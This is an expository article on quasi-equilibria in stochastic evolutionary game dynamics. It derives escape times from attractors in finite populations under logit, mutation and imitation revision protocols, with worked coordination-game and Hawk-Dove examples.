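# Quasi-equilibria and exponential escape times in stochastic learning on finite populations

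## How a finite population learns with noise

Evolutionary game theory studies populations whose members meet at random, play a game, and occasionally change strategy by some simple rule. Economists use it to study drivers choosing routes and buyers choosing between technical standards, and biologists use it to study animals under natural selection. If the population is finite and the rule is partly random, the share of agents using each strategy keeps changing. It may still settle near one value and stay there so long that an observer would mistake that value for an equilibrium, even though the process is certain to leave it eventually. A quasi-equilibrium is a set of states that the process settles into quickly and escapes only after a time that grows exponentially with the number of agents or with how sharply their choices respond to payoffs.

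*Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Foster and Young, 1990) brought the question into game theory. It defined stability for a system under continual random shocks and showed that this differs from the stability of the same system without them. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) and *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) then modeled the shocks as occasional mistakes in individual agents' decisions.

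### The game

A population of N agents plays a symmetric two-player game, in which both players have the same strategies and payoff function. Each agent uses one strategy at a time and plays against another member chosen at random. An agent's average payoff from its strategy then depends only on the population state, which is the share of the population using each strategy.

The running example is a coordination game. Two agents who both play A get 2 each, two who both play B get 1 each, and a mismatched pair gets nothing. Write x for the share playing A. Strategy A earns 2x on average and B earns 1 − x, so A's advantage is

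2x − (1 − x) = 3x − 1,

which is positive when more than a third of the population plays A.

A best reply is a strategy that gives a payoff at least as high as any other, given what everyone else is doing. A Nash equilibrium is a state in which every agent plays a best reply, and it is strict if each agent's best reply is unique. All-A and all-B are strict equilibria. At x = 1/3 the two strategies give the same payoff, so this state is a mixed equilibrium, meaning an equilibrium with more than one strategy in use. Blume (1995) proves in *Population Games* that when agents never err and break ties at random, the strict equilibria are exactly the single states that a best-reply process cannot leave.

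The mixed equilibrium is no longer a Nash equilibrium in a finite population, because agents do not play against themselves. Suppose 33 of 100 agents play A. Each B player faces 33 A players and 66 B players and is indifferent, but each A player faces only 32 other A players and would rather switch to B. If 34 agents play A, the B players want to switch instead. There is no state between these two. Sandholm and Staudigl (2016), in *Large deviations and stochastic stability in the small noise double limit*, prove more generally that in a finite population playing a coordination game without self-matching, only the pure states are Nash equilibria.

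The second game is Hawk-Dove. Two Doves get 2 each and two Hawks get 0. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets 3 and the Dove gets 1. If x is now the share of Hawks, a Hawk earns 3(1 − x) on average and a Dove earns 2 − x. The Hawk's advantage is therefore 1 − 2x, so Hawks do better when they make up less than half the population. Two players who could agree on roles in advance would have a pure equilibrium, with one Hawk and one Dove, but members of a single population have no separate roles. Their equilibrium is the even split, where both strategies earn the same.

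With 50 Hawks among 100 agents, anyone who switches loses 1/99, so the even split is a strict equilibrium, by a margin that vanishes as N grows. Payoffs written as functions of x alone omit corrections of this size, so under them the even split is not strict. The formulas below use these payoffs unless N appears.

### One revision

Time advances in steps of 1/N. At each step, one agent, chosen uniformly at random, reconsiders its strategy, so each of the N agents revises once per unit of time on average. In Sandholm's lecture notes, *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, each agent instead has its own clock and revises when it rings, at random times. Benaïm and Weibull (2003), in *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*, find that all their qualitative results hold in either version.

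The agent looks at the current payoffs, or at another agent, and switches strategy with a probability set by the revision protocol. The agent does not forecast how the population will change. Three protocols cover most of the literature.

Under best response with mutations, the agent plays a best reply with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks a strategy uniformly at random. With two strategies, the random pick is right half the time, so the agent chooses the worse strategy with probability ε/2, regardless of the size of the payoff loss. Some authors write ε for the probability of the wrong choice, which only rescales the parameter.

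Under logit choice, costly mistakes are rarer. A strategy's probability is proportional to exp(β × payoff), where β measures the agents' rationality and its inverse, η = 1/β, is the noise. In the running game a revising agent picks A with probability

L(x) = exp(2βx) / [exp(2βx) + exp(β(1 − x))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(3x − 1))).

At β = 0 all strategies are equally likely, and as β grows the choice approaches the exact best reply. The same formula describes agents who always pick the strategy that looks best but observe each payoff with a random error drawn from the bell-like extreme-value distribution.

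When β = 4 and everybody plays B, choosing A lowers an agent's payoff by 1, and a revising agent does it 1.8 percent of the time. When everybody plays A, choosing B lowers the payoff by 2, and the mistake happens about once in 3,000 revisions. Under best response with mutations at ε = 0.1, the probability of a mistake is 5 percent in both cases. Sandholm warns that such details become more important in the long run, because very long-run behavior depends on the relative probabilities of rare events.

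The third protocol is imitation. The agent observes a randomly chosen other and copies it with a probability that depends on how the two are doing. In the version that Sandholm calls pairwise proportional imitation, an agent playing i switches to j at a rate

xⱼ × max(πⱼ − πᵢ, 0),

where xⱼ is the share playing j and the πs are average payoffs. The factor xⱼ is just the chance of running into a j player. The agent never needs to know it.

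*Imitate if better* is a cruder rule, which the textbook chapter *Analysis of these models* analyzes with the same payoffs as the running game. The revising agent and the agent it observes each play a single match, and the revising agent copies the other if the other did better. For the number of A players to rise, the revising agent must be a B player (probability 1 − x) and must observe an A player (x) who has just met another A player (x). For it to fall, the revising agent must be an A player (x) who observes a B player (1 − x), the A player's match must have failed (1 − x), and the B player's must have succeeded (1 − x). In a large population the two probabilities are x²(1 − x) and x(1 − x)³. The noise comes from the luck of the matching rather than from deliberate mistakes, and it can push the population either way.

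### A chain on a grid

Under any of these protocols, the probabilities for the next state depend on the present state and on nothing earlier, so the process is a Markov chain. With two strategies it lives on the N + 1 points 0, 1/N, 2/N, …, 1. Each revision moves it one point up, one point down, or not at all. (A third strategy makes the grid much bigger: 100 agents then have 5,151 possible states.) The probabilities of a move up and a move down are

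p(x) = (1 − x) × Pr(a B player switches to A),

q(x) = x × Pr(an A player switches to B).

For logit choice these are (1 − x)L(x) and x(1 − L(x)). Suppose 20 of 100 agents play A and β = 4. A pays 0.4 and B pays 0.8, so L = 0.168. The next revision adds an A player with probability 0.134, removes one with probability 0.166, and otherwise changes nothing. The drift toward B is weak, and chance easily outweighs it over a handful of revisions.

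Over many revisions the pull starts to show. In a short time dt there are N dt revisions, each of which changes x by 1/N times p(x) − q(x) on average. The Ns cancel, leaving the mean dynamic, the differential equation for the expected motion of the state:

dx/dt = p(x) − q(x).

For logit choice in the running game it reads

dx/dt = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(3x − 1))) − x.

The share x of agents playing A drifts toward the share of revising agents who would choose A. At β = 4, the two shares are equal when x is about 0.024, 0.235 or 0.9997. The drift moves x toward 0.024 when x is below 0.235, and toward 0.9997 when x is above it.

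The two outer points are attractors. An attractor is a set of states that solutions of the mean dynamic approach from everywhere nearby and never leave once inside. Its basin is the set of all starting points from which solutions approach it. The boundary between the basins lies below the game's threshold of 1/3. At x = 1/3 the payoffs tie, so half of the revising agents choose A, more than the third who currently play it, and so x rises.

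The protocol thus moves the boundary even though the game stays the same:

| Protocol | Mean dynamic in the running game | Attractors | Boundary between basins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response with mutations, ε = 0.1 | 0.05 − x below 1/3, 0.95 − x above | 0.05 and 0.95 | 1/3 |
| Logit choice, β = 4 | L(x) − x | 0.024 and 0.9997 | 0.235 |
| Imitate if better | x(1 − x)(3x − 1 − x²) | 0 and 1 | 0.382 |

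The attractors under the first two protocols are not Nash equilibria. At x = 0.024, a few agents in every hundred play A even though B has the higher payoff, and others switch to A by mistake as fast as these agents switch back to B.

The mean dynamic approximates the chain well for a limited time. Benaïm and Weibull show that, for a fixed time span and distance, the probability that the chain strays further than that distance from the mean dynamic's solution within that span falls exponentially in N. Their proof requires switching probabilities that vary continuously with the state. Logit choice meets this condition, but best response with mutations does not, because its probabilities jump at the threshold. Typical fluctuations shrink more slowly, like 1/√N. In a Hawk-Dove simulation in *Analysis of these models*, the share of Hawks hovered around one half with a standard deviation of 0.108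 for 20 agents, 0.044 for 200 and 0.012 for 2,000.

### Where the chain spends its time

With logit choice or mutations, every strategy has a positive probability at every revision, so the chain can get from any state to any other. It therefore has exactly one stationary distribution μ, which gives the long-run share of time the process spends in each state and the probability of finding it there at a distant date, regardless of where it started.

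With two strategies there is an explicit formula. Over a long period the chain must step up from x − 1/N to x as often as it steps down from x to x − 1/N, give or take one step, so

μ(x − 1/N) p(x − 1/N) = μ(x) q(x).

Chaining these equations together from 0 upward gives

μ(x) / μ(0) = ∏ p((j − 1)/N) / q(j/N), with j running from 1 to Nx.

Sandholm evaluates the formula for Stag Hunt, a game in which hunting hare pays 2 whatever the partner does, while hunting stag pays 3 if both do it and 0 otherwise. If x is the share hunting hare, hare's advantage is 2 − 3(1 − x) = 3x − 1, the same as A's in the running game. Logit choice and best response with mutations respond only to this difference, so the results carry over with A in place of hare. With 100 agents and ε = 0.1, nearly all of the long-run weight falls on states with at least 88 agents playing A. Under logit choice with β = 4, virtually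 all of it falls on 99 or 100. The attractor near all-B, where the mean dynamic would hold a population forever, gets next to nothing. (States that keep positive weight as the noise goes to zero are called stochastically stable.)

Pure imitation behaves differently, because nobody can copy a strategy that nobody uses. At x = 0 there is no A player to copy, so p(0) = 0, and for the same reason q(1) = 0. Benaïm and Weibull give the general condition: agents never switch to an unused strategy, and any strategy used by some but not all agents has a positive chance of losing a user. Under this condition, the chain reaches a state with a single strategy left with probability one and stays there, which biologists call fixation.

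In Hawk-Dove under *imitate if better*, a finite population will end up as all Hawks or all Doves, even though the mean dynamic, dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x), leads away from both states and toward the even split. Adding even a tiny probability of mutation lets the population leave those states and restores a unique stationary distribution.

### Staying put and having to leave

Suppose 100 agents all start by playing B under logit choice with β = 4. Under the mean dynamic, the share playing A rises slowly to 0.024 and stays there. In the chain, however, the number of A players can rise by chance from 2 to 24, which is past the boundary. The most direct route is 22 consecutive switches to A, each with a probability between 2 and 17 percent. This sequence is very unlikely, though slower routes with some switches back to B add to the chance of crossing. Because that chance never falls below a fixed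 positive level, the population will cross the boundary if the process runs long enough.

The two statements are consistent because they take their limits in different orders. The mean dynamic approximates the random process over a fixed span of time as the population grows, whereas escape is certain for a fixed population as time goes on. Blume called the usual defense of deterministic models, that they are large-population limits of random ones, ill-founded. Benaïm and Weibull later proved that this defense works for bounded stretches of time, but Blume's objection still holds for the indefinite future.

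An example in *Analysis of these models* shows how long a bounded stretch can last. Thirty agents play Hawk-Dove under *imitate if better*, with a noise level of one in ten billion, and 28 of them start as Hawks. The population gets close to the even split after roughly 390 revisions, or 13 per agent, and stays there until about the ten-millionth revision. The stationary distribution puts most of its weight on all-Hawk, but it describes the population well only after some ten billion revisions, or more than 300 million per agent. Neither the mean dynamic nor the stationary distribution gives the length of the wait or how fast it grows with N and β.

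## What a quasi-equilibrium is and why it need not be strict

Game theorists have no agreed definition of "quasi-equilibrium", and those who study long waits of this kind more often write "metastable" or "quasi-stationary". *Learning on-the-fly quasi-stationarity diagnostics from low-dimensional surrogates* (Blassel, 2026) describes metastability as a gap between two timescales, where a process fluctuates quickly within a region of states but rarely moves between regions. This description fits protein folding and climate models as well as games. Benaïm and Weibull use "metastable" more narrowly, for a process that starts in a basin of the mean dynamic but is certain to leave it eventually and stay out forever. *Quasi-stationary states of game-driven systems* (2020) uses the word for behavior that neither immediate fixation nor the mean dynamic describes.

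### Two clocks

Take a set S of population states, such as the basin near all-B in the running game, and let N grow. S is a quasi-equilibrium in N if it meets two conditions:

- Settling is fast. From a start well inside S, the process forgets where it started in a time that grows more slowly than any exponential in N. Often this time does not grow at all.
- Escape is slow. For some constant c > 0, the probability of leaving S before time e^(cN) goes to zero as N grows.

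A quasi-equilibrium in β is defined by keeping the population size fixed and replacing N with β in both conditions. Neither condition involves payoffs or best replies. Strictly speaking, the definition applies to a family of processes, because a single population of 100 agents has only one escape time, which is not enough to define a growth rate.

Without the settling condition, there would be no typical behavior inside S to describe. The survey *Quasi-stationary distributions and population processes* (2011) raises this issue for populations that are certain to die out. Such a population may reach its typical pre-extinction state well before it usually dies out, or so late that hardly any population survives long enough to reach it.

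In the running game with logit choice and β = 4, the settling time is easier to find than the escape time. Near the attractor at 0.024, small deviations decay under the mean dynamic at a rate of 0.72, so they halve in about one unit of time, whatever the population size.

### Why attraction is enough

Benaïm and Weibull's bound on how far the chain strays from the mean dynamic has this form:

Pr(the chain strays by δ or more before time T) ≤ 2m exp(−δ²kN).

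Here m is the number of shares that can vary independently, which is one when there are two strategies. The number k does not depend on N, but it shrinks with T like exp(−2ΛT)/T, where Λ is an upper limit on the rate at which neighboring solutions of the mean dynamic separate. For a given N, the bound therefore becomes useless once T exceeds roughly (log N)/(2Λ), which is far shorter than a time exponential in N.

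An attractor gets around this limit, because it lets the argument start afresh after every unit of time. Choose a region U around the attractor such that the mean dynamic, in one unit of time, carries every state in U to a point at least δ inside its edge. The chain can be outside U at the end of that unit only if it has strayed by δ from the solution it started on. If it has not, it is still in U, and the next unit begins with a new solution and no accumulated error. (Between these checks the chain may poke slightly past the edge of U, but it stays in the basin.) Adding up the probabilities over t units gives

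Pr(escape by time t) ≤ 2m(t + 1)e^(−cN), with c = δ²k and k taken at T = 1.

The mean escape time is then at least e^(cN)/(4m) − 1. The bound on the probability is more informative than the bound on the mean, because it still goes to zero when t grows exponentially in N at a rate below c, as the second condition of the definition requires.

The bound shows the exponential form but is a poor estimate of the actual wait. For the all-B trap at β = 4, the constants in the proof make c about one in a million, far below the true rate, so the bound is uninformative until the population reaches roughly a million agents.

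Benaïm and Weibull also prove that a large population spends almost all of its time before escape near the attractor states that the mean dynamic keeps returning to, and almost none near states that solutions only pass through. In the running game, the whole interval from 0.024 to 0.9997 is an attractor, but nearly all of its states lie on the way from the boundary at 0.235 to one end or the other, so the population is rarely near them. If the attractor is a cycle, the population keeps going round it, so a quasi-equilibrium can be a loop of states as well as a neighborhood of a single state.

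Payoffs enter this argument only through the mean dynamic. A large population stays near a state because expected motion points toward it from every side. A strict equilibrium can produce this motion, since when choices are sharp enough, nearly every agent who revises chooses the unique best reply and the population moves back. But the even split in Hawk-Dove also attracts the population, although both strategies earn the same there. Antal and Scheuring, in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, find that fixation is slow in games where the stable state is a mixture of this kind. The same proof also covers the logit attractor at 0.024, which is not a Nash equilibrium.

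Strictness is also not sufficient for a quasi-equilibrium. All-B is a strict equilibrium of the running game at every β, but at β = 3 the logit dynamic has no rest point near it. Mistakes raise the share playing A faster than corrections lower it, and a large population that starts at all-B crosses the one-third threshold within about 20 units of time.

### The distribution inside the trap

A population in a trap still fluctuates, and the stationary distribution is the wrong description of those fluctuations, since it averages over the whole future, including the time after escape. The right one is the quasi-stationary distribution. Faure and Schreiber (2011), in *Quasi-stationary distributions for randomly perturbed dynamical systems*, define it as a distribution μ over the states in S that reproduces itself as long as the process has not left. If P(x, y) is the probability of moving from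 x to y in one step, then for every y in S

Σ μ(x)P(x, y) = s μ(y), summing over x in S,

where s is the probability of still being in S after one step. With finitely many states, μ comes from the transition matrix with all states outside S struck out. It is the left eigenvector that belongs to the largest eigenvalue, s.

In a population of ten under logit choice with β = 4, the all-B basin contains the states with zero, one or two A players. The population escapes the basin when it reaches three A players.

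| A players | Quasi-stationary probability | Mean revisions until escape from this state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.844 | 334 |
| 1 | 0.133 | 278 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 157 |

Escape is possible only from the state with two A players, where the next revision adds a third with probability 0.134. A population that starts from μ therefore escapes at the next revision with probability 0.023 × 0.134, or about 0.0031. If it does not escape, its distribution is μ again, so the probability at the following revision is the same. The chance of lasting n revisions is 0.9969ⁿ, and the mean wait is 322 revisions, or 32 per agent. The mean remaining wait is still 322 revisions for a population that has already lasted a thousand.

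For any trap, if the process starts from μ, the number of steps until escape has a geometric distribution, which is nearly exponential when waits are long. In continuous time the distribution is exactly exponential, as *Computing the Yaglom limit of Markov chains with a single exit state* (2024) notes. Where the process exits is independent of when it exits, because it always leaves from the same distribution μ. For example, the even split in Hawk-Dove has two ways out under imitation, and the length of the stay doesn't help predict which one the population will take.

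People who simulate such systems use this in the parallel replica method, which Blassel describes. They start many independent copies from μ and run them in parallel until one escapes. With 100 copies, the first escape comes 100 times sooner on average, and multiplying its time by 100 gives exactly the same distribution as a single copy's escape time. The method depends on knowing when the process has settled into μ. The distance to μ typically shrinks exponentially, at a rate set by the gap between the two largest eigenvalues. In the population of ten, that distance eventually halves about every six revisions, whereas the chance of still being in the trap halves every 223.

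A set can have a quasi-stationary distribution without holding the process for long, because the distribution exists under weak conditions and s may be well below one. Faure and Schreiber give conditions under which s is extremely close to one. They study processes that have absorbing states (states the process cannot leave, such as extinction or fixation) and whose random deviations from a deterministic rule become exponentially unlikely as the system size K grows. If the deterministic rule has an attractor away from the absorbing states, then 1 − s is at most e^(−cK), and the mean time to absorption grows exponentially with K.

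The core of their proof uses a region around the attractor that the deterministic rule maps well inside itself, so that only an exponentially unlikely jump leads out. Under μ, the probability in every region shrinks by the same factor s at each step, so the distribution as a whole cannot lose probability faster than this region does. With further conditions, including that absorption is reasonably likely near the final states, they show that μ concentrates on the attractors as the system grows. If the final states themselves attract everything, μ concentrates on them instead, and nothing keeps the population away from them. Their applications include evolutionary games.

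Concentration on the attractor holds for large systems, but a population of moderate size can behave differently. *Seasonal Floquet states in a game-driven evolutionary dynamics* (2015) simulates two finite populations that play the Battle of the Sexes against each other. With constant payoffs, the mean dynamic spirals into the even split, and the states of the finite populations spread out according to a quasi-stationary distribution. With periodically varying payoffs, the populations settle into a long-lived state clearly different from the cycle in the mean dynamic. *Quasi-stationary states of game-driven systems* interprets the long-lived state of a similar game with constant payoffs as a stochastic Hopf bifurcation, the noisy counterpart of a change from a rest point to a cycle.

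### What a mean escape time hides

The mean wait in the last row of the table is misleading because it averages short waits with long ones. Starting from two A players, the mean is 157 revisions, but few runs take close to that. After about nine revisions on average, the population either reaches three A players (56 percent of runs) or returns to all-B (44 percent). The runs that return to all-B then wait another 334 revisions on average.

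The mean escape time can grow exponentially with the population size N even if the population often leaves almost at once. Suppose the population leaves within one unit of time in half of all runs and stays for e^N units in the other half. The mean escape time is then at least e^N/2.

In *Fast convergence in evolutionary models*, Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof (2016) say that a family of processes "leaves a set A slowly" if, for every fixed time T and every open set U that contains A and its boundary, the probability of leaving U by time T goes to zero as N grows, even from the worst starting point in A. They reject the weaker requirement that the mean escape time go to infinity, because a process could meet it through a small chance of getting stuck. The definition uses U so that small departures from A don't count as escapes. For example, a process that steps from all-B to a state where one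 player uses strategy A, and then straight back, has left the exact state but stayed near it.

Even without a mixture of quick and slow exits, the mean exit time is a poor guide to how long a single run lasts. An exponentially distributed exit time has a standard deviation equal to its mean. About one run in ten ends within a tenth of the mean, and one in twenty lasts at least three times the mean. Traulsen and Hauert (2008) warn that mean fixation times in games with stable coexistence are averages over a very broad distribution.

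For sets toward which the process drifts from outside, Ellison and colleagues prove that the probability of staying beyond any given time is at least as high as for an exponential variable with mean e^(cN). Their definition of slow leaving is much weaker, requiring only that the wait outlast every fixed T as N grows. Waits that grow like log N or N satisfy it, so a process can leave a set slowly without being in a quasi-equilibrium.

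### Waits that grow without a trap

At β = 4, the unstable rest point between the two basins is x = 0.235. Benaïm and Weibull prove two seemingly contradictory results about such points. As N grows, the time to leave any neighborhood of the rest point goes to infinity if the starting states converge to that point, but stays bounded if they converge to a nearby state from which the mean dynamic moves away.

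Both results follow from how slowly solutions of the mean dynamic start to move near a rest point. A solution that starts at the rest point stays there, and one that starts nearby takes longer to leave the closer it starts. For any fixed starting distance, the time to leave is fixed. The random process behaves the same way, except that chance pushes it off the rest point.

The size of those pushes determines the wait. Random revisions soon move the population a distance of order 1/√N from the boundary. The mean dynamic then makes this distance grow exponentially at a rate of about 1.16, so after t units of time it is of order e^(1.16t)/√N. It reaches a fixed size when t is about (ln N)/(2 × 1.16), so each tenfold increase in the population adds about one unit of time. The wait grows without bound as N increases, as the first result requires, but going from a hundred agents to a million adds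 only about four units.

Escape takes longer under neutral drift. Suppose payoffs play no part, and a revising agent copies someone drawn at random from the whole population. Then p(x) and q(x) both equal x(1 − x), so the mean dynamic is zero everywhere and every state is a rest point. The population has no average tendency to move away from an even split or to return to it.

Ellison and colleagues remark that if some nonnegative index V of the population state falls by at least a/N² per revision on average until the process reaches its target, the mean wait is at most NV/a units of time. For fixation, V = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x) satisfies this with a = 1, so the mean wait from an even split is at most N ln 2, or 69 units for 100 agents and 693 for 1,000. For large N this bound is close to the exact value. Making the population ten times larger therefore makes the wait about ten times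 longer, whereas in a quasi-equilibrium it raises the exponential factor in the wait to the tenth power.

Neutral drift also fails the comparison of the two timescales. Its quasi-stationary distribution is uniform over all mixed states, and from it the population fixes with probability 2/N² per revision, so the mean wait is N/2 units. The process approaches that distribution on a timescale of N/4 units, only half as long, so the population may well fix on one strategy before the effect of its starting state has faded.

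### How the noise is measured

The model of online popularity in *Ergodic and Metastable Behavior of Stochastic Popularity Dynamics in Social Networks* (Ravazzi, Frasca and Cocca, 2026) raises a different difficulty. It has n users and several competing channels. In each round, every user decides whether to engage with each channel, separately for each one. The probability of engaging is a weighted average of three things: how many of the user's contacts engaged with the channel in the last round, the channel's share of all engagement, and its fixed quality, which has weight γ. Quality acts as the noise, because only quality can lead a user to engage with a channel that nobody follows.

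At γ = 0, a monopoly, in which every user engages with one channel and no other, lasts forever. For small positive γ, the paper proves that the probability of leaving an exact monopoly in a given round is proportional to γ, so the monopoly's expected duration is of order 1/γ. In one of the paper's simulated settings, 20 users choose among three channels with qualities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. If the best channel has a monopoly and γ = 0.001, each user departs from it with probability about 0.001 per round, so some user does so about once in 50 rounds.

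That is the time until the first stray click, from which the monopoly usually recovers. But on a connected network without quality effects, any channel with at least one engaged user has a positive chance of taking over completely. For a fixed number of users, this chance does not vanish as γ shrinks, so the time until another channel takes over is also of order 1/γ.

Whether a wait of 1/γ is exponential depends on the scale used to measure the noise. Suppose agents make mistakes with probability ε, and escape takes k mistakes in quick succession. The wait is then of order 1/εᵏ, a power of 1/ε. Under logit choice, a mistake that lowers an agent's payoff by one unit has a probability close to e^(−β) when β is large. If we set ε = e^(−β), the same wait is of order e^(kβ), which is exponential in β.

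| Mistake probability ε | β = ln(1/ε) | Wait if one mistake suffices | Wait if three are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 1,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

With γ in place of ε, the monopolies meet the definition of a quasi-equilibrium in β, with k = 1. The definition is easy to meet for a fixed population, because any state that the process never leaves without noise, and quickly returns to after a small disturbance, satisfies it. The coefficient of β in the exponent is more informative, since it depends on how many mistakes an escape needs and how much payoff is lost by making them.

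Rescaling the noise does not make escape times grow with N, and by that measure the monopolies are not traps. If all users have equal weights and influence one another equally, a large population's engagement moves each round toward a split proportional to quality, closing a fraction of the gap roughly equal to γ times the channels' total quality. At γ = 0 there is no expected shift, and the shares drift neutrally. With γ fixed, adding users makes a monopoly easier to leave, since more people can stray in any round and the random fluctuations that could restore it get smaller. Ravazzi and colleagues prove only for a fixed number of users that the process spends nearly all its time in monopolies as γ goes to zero. For 20 users and three channels, their bound takes effect only when γ is below 10⁻⁴⁰, although their simulations show long monopolies at 0.001.

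## Escape times with two strategies

With two strategies, the number of A players changes by at most one per revision. A population that goes from no A players to m must pass through every number in between, so the mean time to reach m is the sum of the mean times for the single steps. Each step's mean time has an exact formula for any population size.

### One more A player

When k agents play A, the next revision adds an A player with probability pₖ and removes one with probability qₖ. The stationary distribution gives this state weight μₖ and satisfies the detailed balance equation μₖpₖ = μₖ₊₁qₖ₊₁.

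Now change the chain so that it cannot rise above k. When a revision in state k would add an A player, the state stays as it is, and we count an attempt. Detailed balance still holds for every pair of neighboring states up to k, so the changed chain has the old weights μ₀, …, μₖ, rescaled to add up to one. It spends a share μₖ/(μ₀ + … + μₖ) of its time in state k, and a fraction pₖ of the revisions there are attempts. The mean number of revisions from one attempt to the next is therefore

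(μ₀ + … + μₖ) / (pₖμₖ).

After each attempt the changed chain is in state k, so this is also the mean time the original chain takes to get from k to k + 1. Adding up the steps gives

mean time from 0 to m = Σ [1/(pₖμₖ)] × (μ₀ + … + μₖ), summing over k from 0 to m − 1.

The result is in revisions, and dividing by N converts it to units of time. The factor μ₀ + … + μₖ is the share of time the chain spends with k or fewer A players, and the product pₖμₖ is the share of revisions that take it from k to k + 1. This step takes a long time if the chain spends much of its time at or below k and rarely moves from k to k + 1. Only ratios of weights matter, so there is no need to compute μ₀.

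For ten agents under logit choice with β = 4, the three steps from all-B to three A players take 56, 121 and 157 revisions on average, which add up to the 334 in the earlier table. Doering, Sargsyan and Sander derive an equivalent formula for the time until a population dies out in *Extinction times for birth-death processes*, by solving the equation that links the mean times from neighboring states.

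In larger populations, a few steps account for nearly all of the wait. With 50 agents and β = 5, the first A player appears after 149 revisions on average. The step from 5 to 6 A players takes about 90,000 revisions, the step from 13 to 14 19 million, and the step from 20 to 21 89,000. The boundary between the basins lies at 13.3 agents. As in the population of ten, the mean for the step next to the boundary combines short waits with very long ones.

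### Valleys and peaks

The exact sum is easy to compute but doesn't show how the wait grows with N. For that we need the weights in a large population. Each weight is a product of ratios of up and down probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and for large N this sum is close to N times an integral. Define a function S by S(0) = 0 and

S′(x) = ln(q(x)/p(x)).

The stationary weight of state x is then roughly e^(−NS(x)). S increases with x where a step down is more likely than a step up, and decreases where a step up is more likely. It therefore has a local minimum at each attractor and a local maximum at each unstable rest point, and the mean dynamic always moves toward lower values of S.

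Let a be the attractor the population starts near and b the unstable rest point it has to pass. For states well above a, the sum μ₀ + … + μₖ hardly changes with k, because nearly all the weight is in the valley. It is of order e^(−NS(a)). The factor 1/(pₖμₖ) is of order e^(NS(k/N)), which is largest at the peak. The sum has at most N terms, so it grows at the same exponential rate as its largest term:

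escape time ≈ exp(N[S(b) − S(a)]), up to a factor that changes much more slowly with N.

The height of the climb is the exponent per agent in the escape time. It depends on the up and down probabilities at every point from a to b, so escape times can differ greatly between two traps of the same width.

### The factor in front

Laplace's method estimates a sum of exponentials from the terms near the largest one. Near the valley, S is close to a parabola with curvature S″(a), so the weights form a bell curve that sums to about μ(a) × √(2πN/S″(a)). Near the peak, the reciprocals 1/μₖ also form a bell curve, which sums to about √(2πN/|S″(b)|) / μ(b).

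The ratio μ(a)/μ(b) needs one refinement. The trapezoid rule, which Doering and colleagues use for this step, gives the weights more exactly as a constant times e^(−NS(x))/√(p(x)q(x)). At a rest point p equals q, so the square root is just p. Putting the pieces together and dividing by N gives the escape time in units of N revisions:

T ≈ 2π / [p(a) √(S″(a)|S″(b)|)] × exp(N[S(b) − S(a)]).

About √N states matter in the valley and about √N at the peak. Their product cancels the division by N, so the prefactor doesn't depend on N. The prefactor is large when the population changes slowly at the attractor, that is, when p(a) is small, or when the valley or the peak is broad. Escudero and Kamenev (2008), in *Switching rates of multi-step reactions*, derive the same result from the quasi-stationary distribution by matching its shape in the trap to the steady flow of probability on the far side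 of the peak.

T is the mean time to get well past b. When N is large, the mean time to reach b is about half of T, because a population at b is about equally likely to continue past it or fall back.

The method works only if S has a smooth peak. Under best response with mutations, S has a sharp corner at x = 1/3 because choice probabilities jump there. Only a few states near the corner matter, however large N is, and the prefactor shrinks like 1/√N. Doering and colleagues find the same power of N for extinction, where the population escapes over the edge of the state space rather than a rounded peak. In both cases, the exponent is still the height of the climb.

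### The running game at β = 5

Under logit choice, the ratio q(x)/p(x) is x/(1 − x) × exp(−β(3x − 1)), so the slope of the landscape is

S′(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)) − β(3x − 1),

and integrating it gives

S(x) = x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x) − β(3x²/2 − x).

At β = 5, the slope is zero at three points:

| Rest point | x | S(x) |
|---|---|---|
| B-side attractor | 0.0075 | −0.0071 |
| Boundary | 0.2655 | 0.2201 |
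| A-side attractor | 0.99995 | −2.5000 |

The climb out of the B side is 0.227 per agent, compared with 2.72 for the A side. With each additional agent, escape from the B side takes about 25 percent longer, and with ten more it takes nearly ten times as long.

The prefactor for leaving the B side is 24.6. Only one revision in 135 adds an A player at the attractor, and the curvatures reduce this factor of 135 to 24.6. The table compares the resulting estimates with the exact sum for the time a population takes to go from all-B to an even split. All times are in units of N revisions.

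| N | exp(0.227N) | With the prefactor | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 86,000 | 2.11 million | 2.19 million |
| 100 | 7.4 billion | 181 billion | 184 billion |

If every agent revises about once a day, a population of 50 stays on the B side for an average of 6,000 years, and a population of 100 for an average of 500 million years. The formula's error is 4 percent for 50 agents and 2 percent for 100.

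This accuracy is better than the derivation suggests. Escudero and Kamenev assume that the number of individuals at the stable point is large, but here the attractor corresponds to 0.37 A players out of 50, or 0.75 out of 100, and the weights near it look nothing like a bell curve. The formula works because the error from replacing small factorials with a smooth approximation nearly cancels the error from replacing a lopsided distribution with a bell curve. The two errors cancel exactly for a Poisson distribution, which the weights near all-B resemble.

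Leaving the A side takes far longer. With 50 agents the exponential factor alone is about 10⁵⁹, and with 100 it is about 10¹¹⁸. Because of this difference, nearly all the weight of the stationary distribution is near all-A.

### What makes the climb high

S has two parts. The term β(x − 3x²/2) is the sum of the payoff losses, multiplied by β, of the agents who switch to A one after another. Between the attractor and the boundary, these losses raise S by 0.762. The logarithms in S come from the number of ways to choose which agents play A, and they lower S by 0.535. There is one way for nobody to play A but about 2 × 10²⁴ ways for 27 out of 100 agents to do so, so the state at the boundary is much easier to reach than any particular assignment of strategies to agents.

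Since the payoff part grows with β while the counting part does not, a moderate change in rationality can have a huge effect on the escape time. At β = 4 the climb is 0.084 per agent, and 100 agents leave the B side after about 88,000 units of time on average. Raising β to 5 makes the average escape time two million times longer. Lowering β far enough removes the valley.

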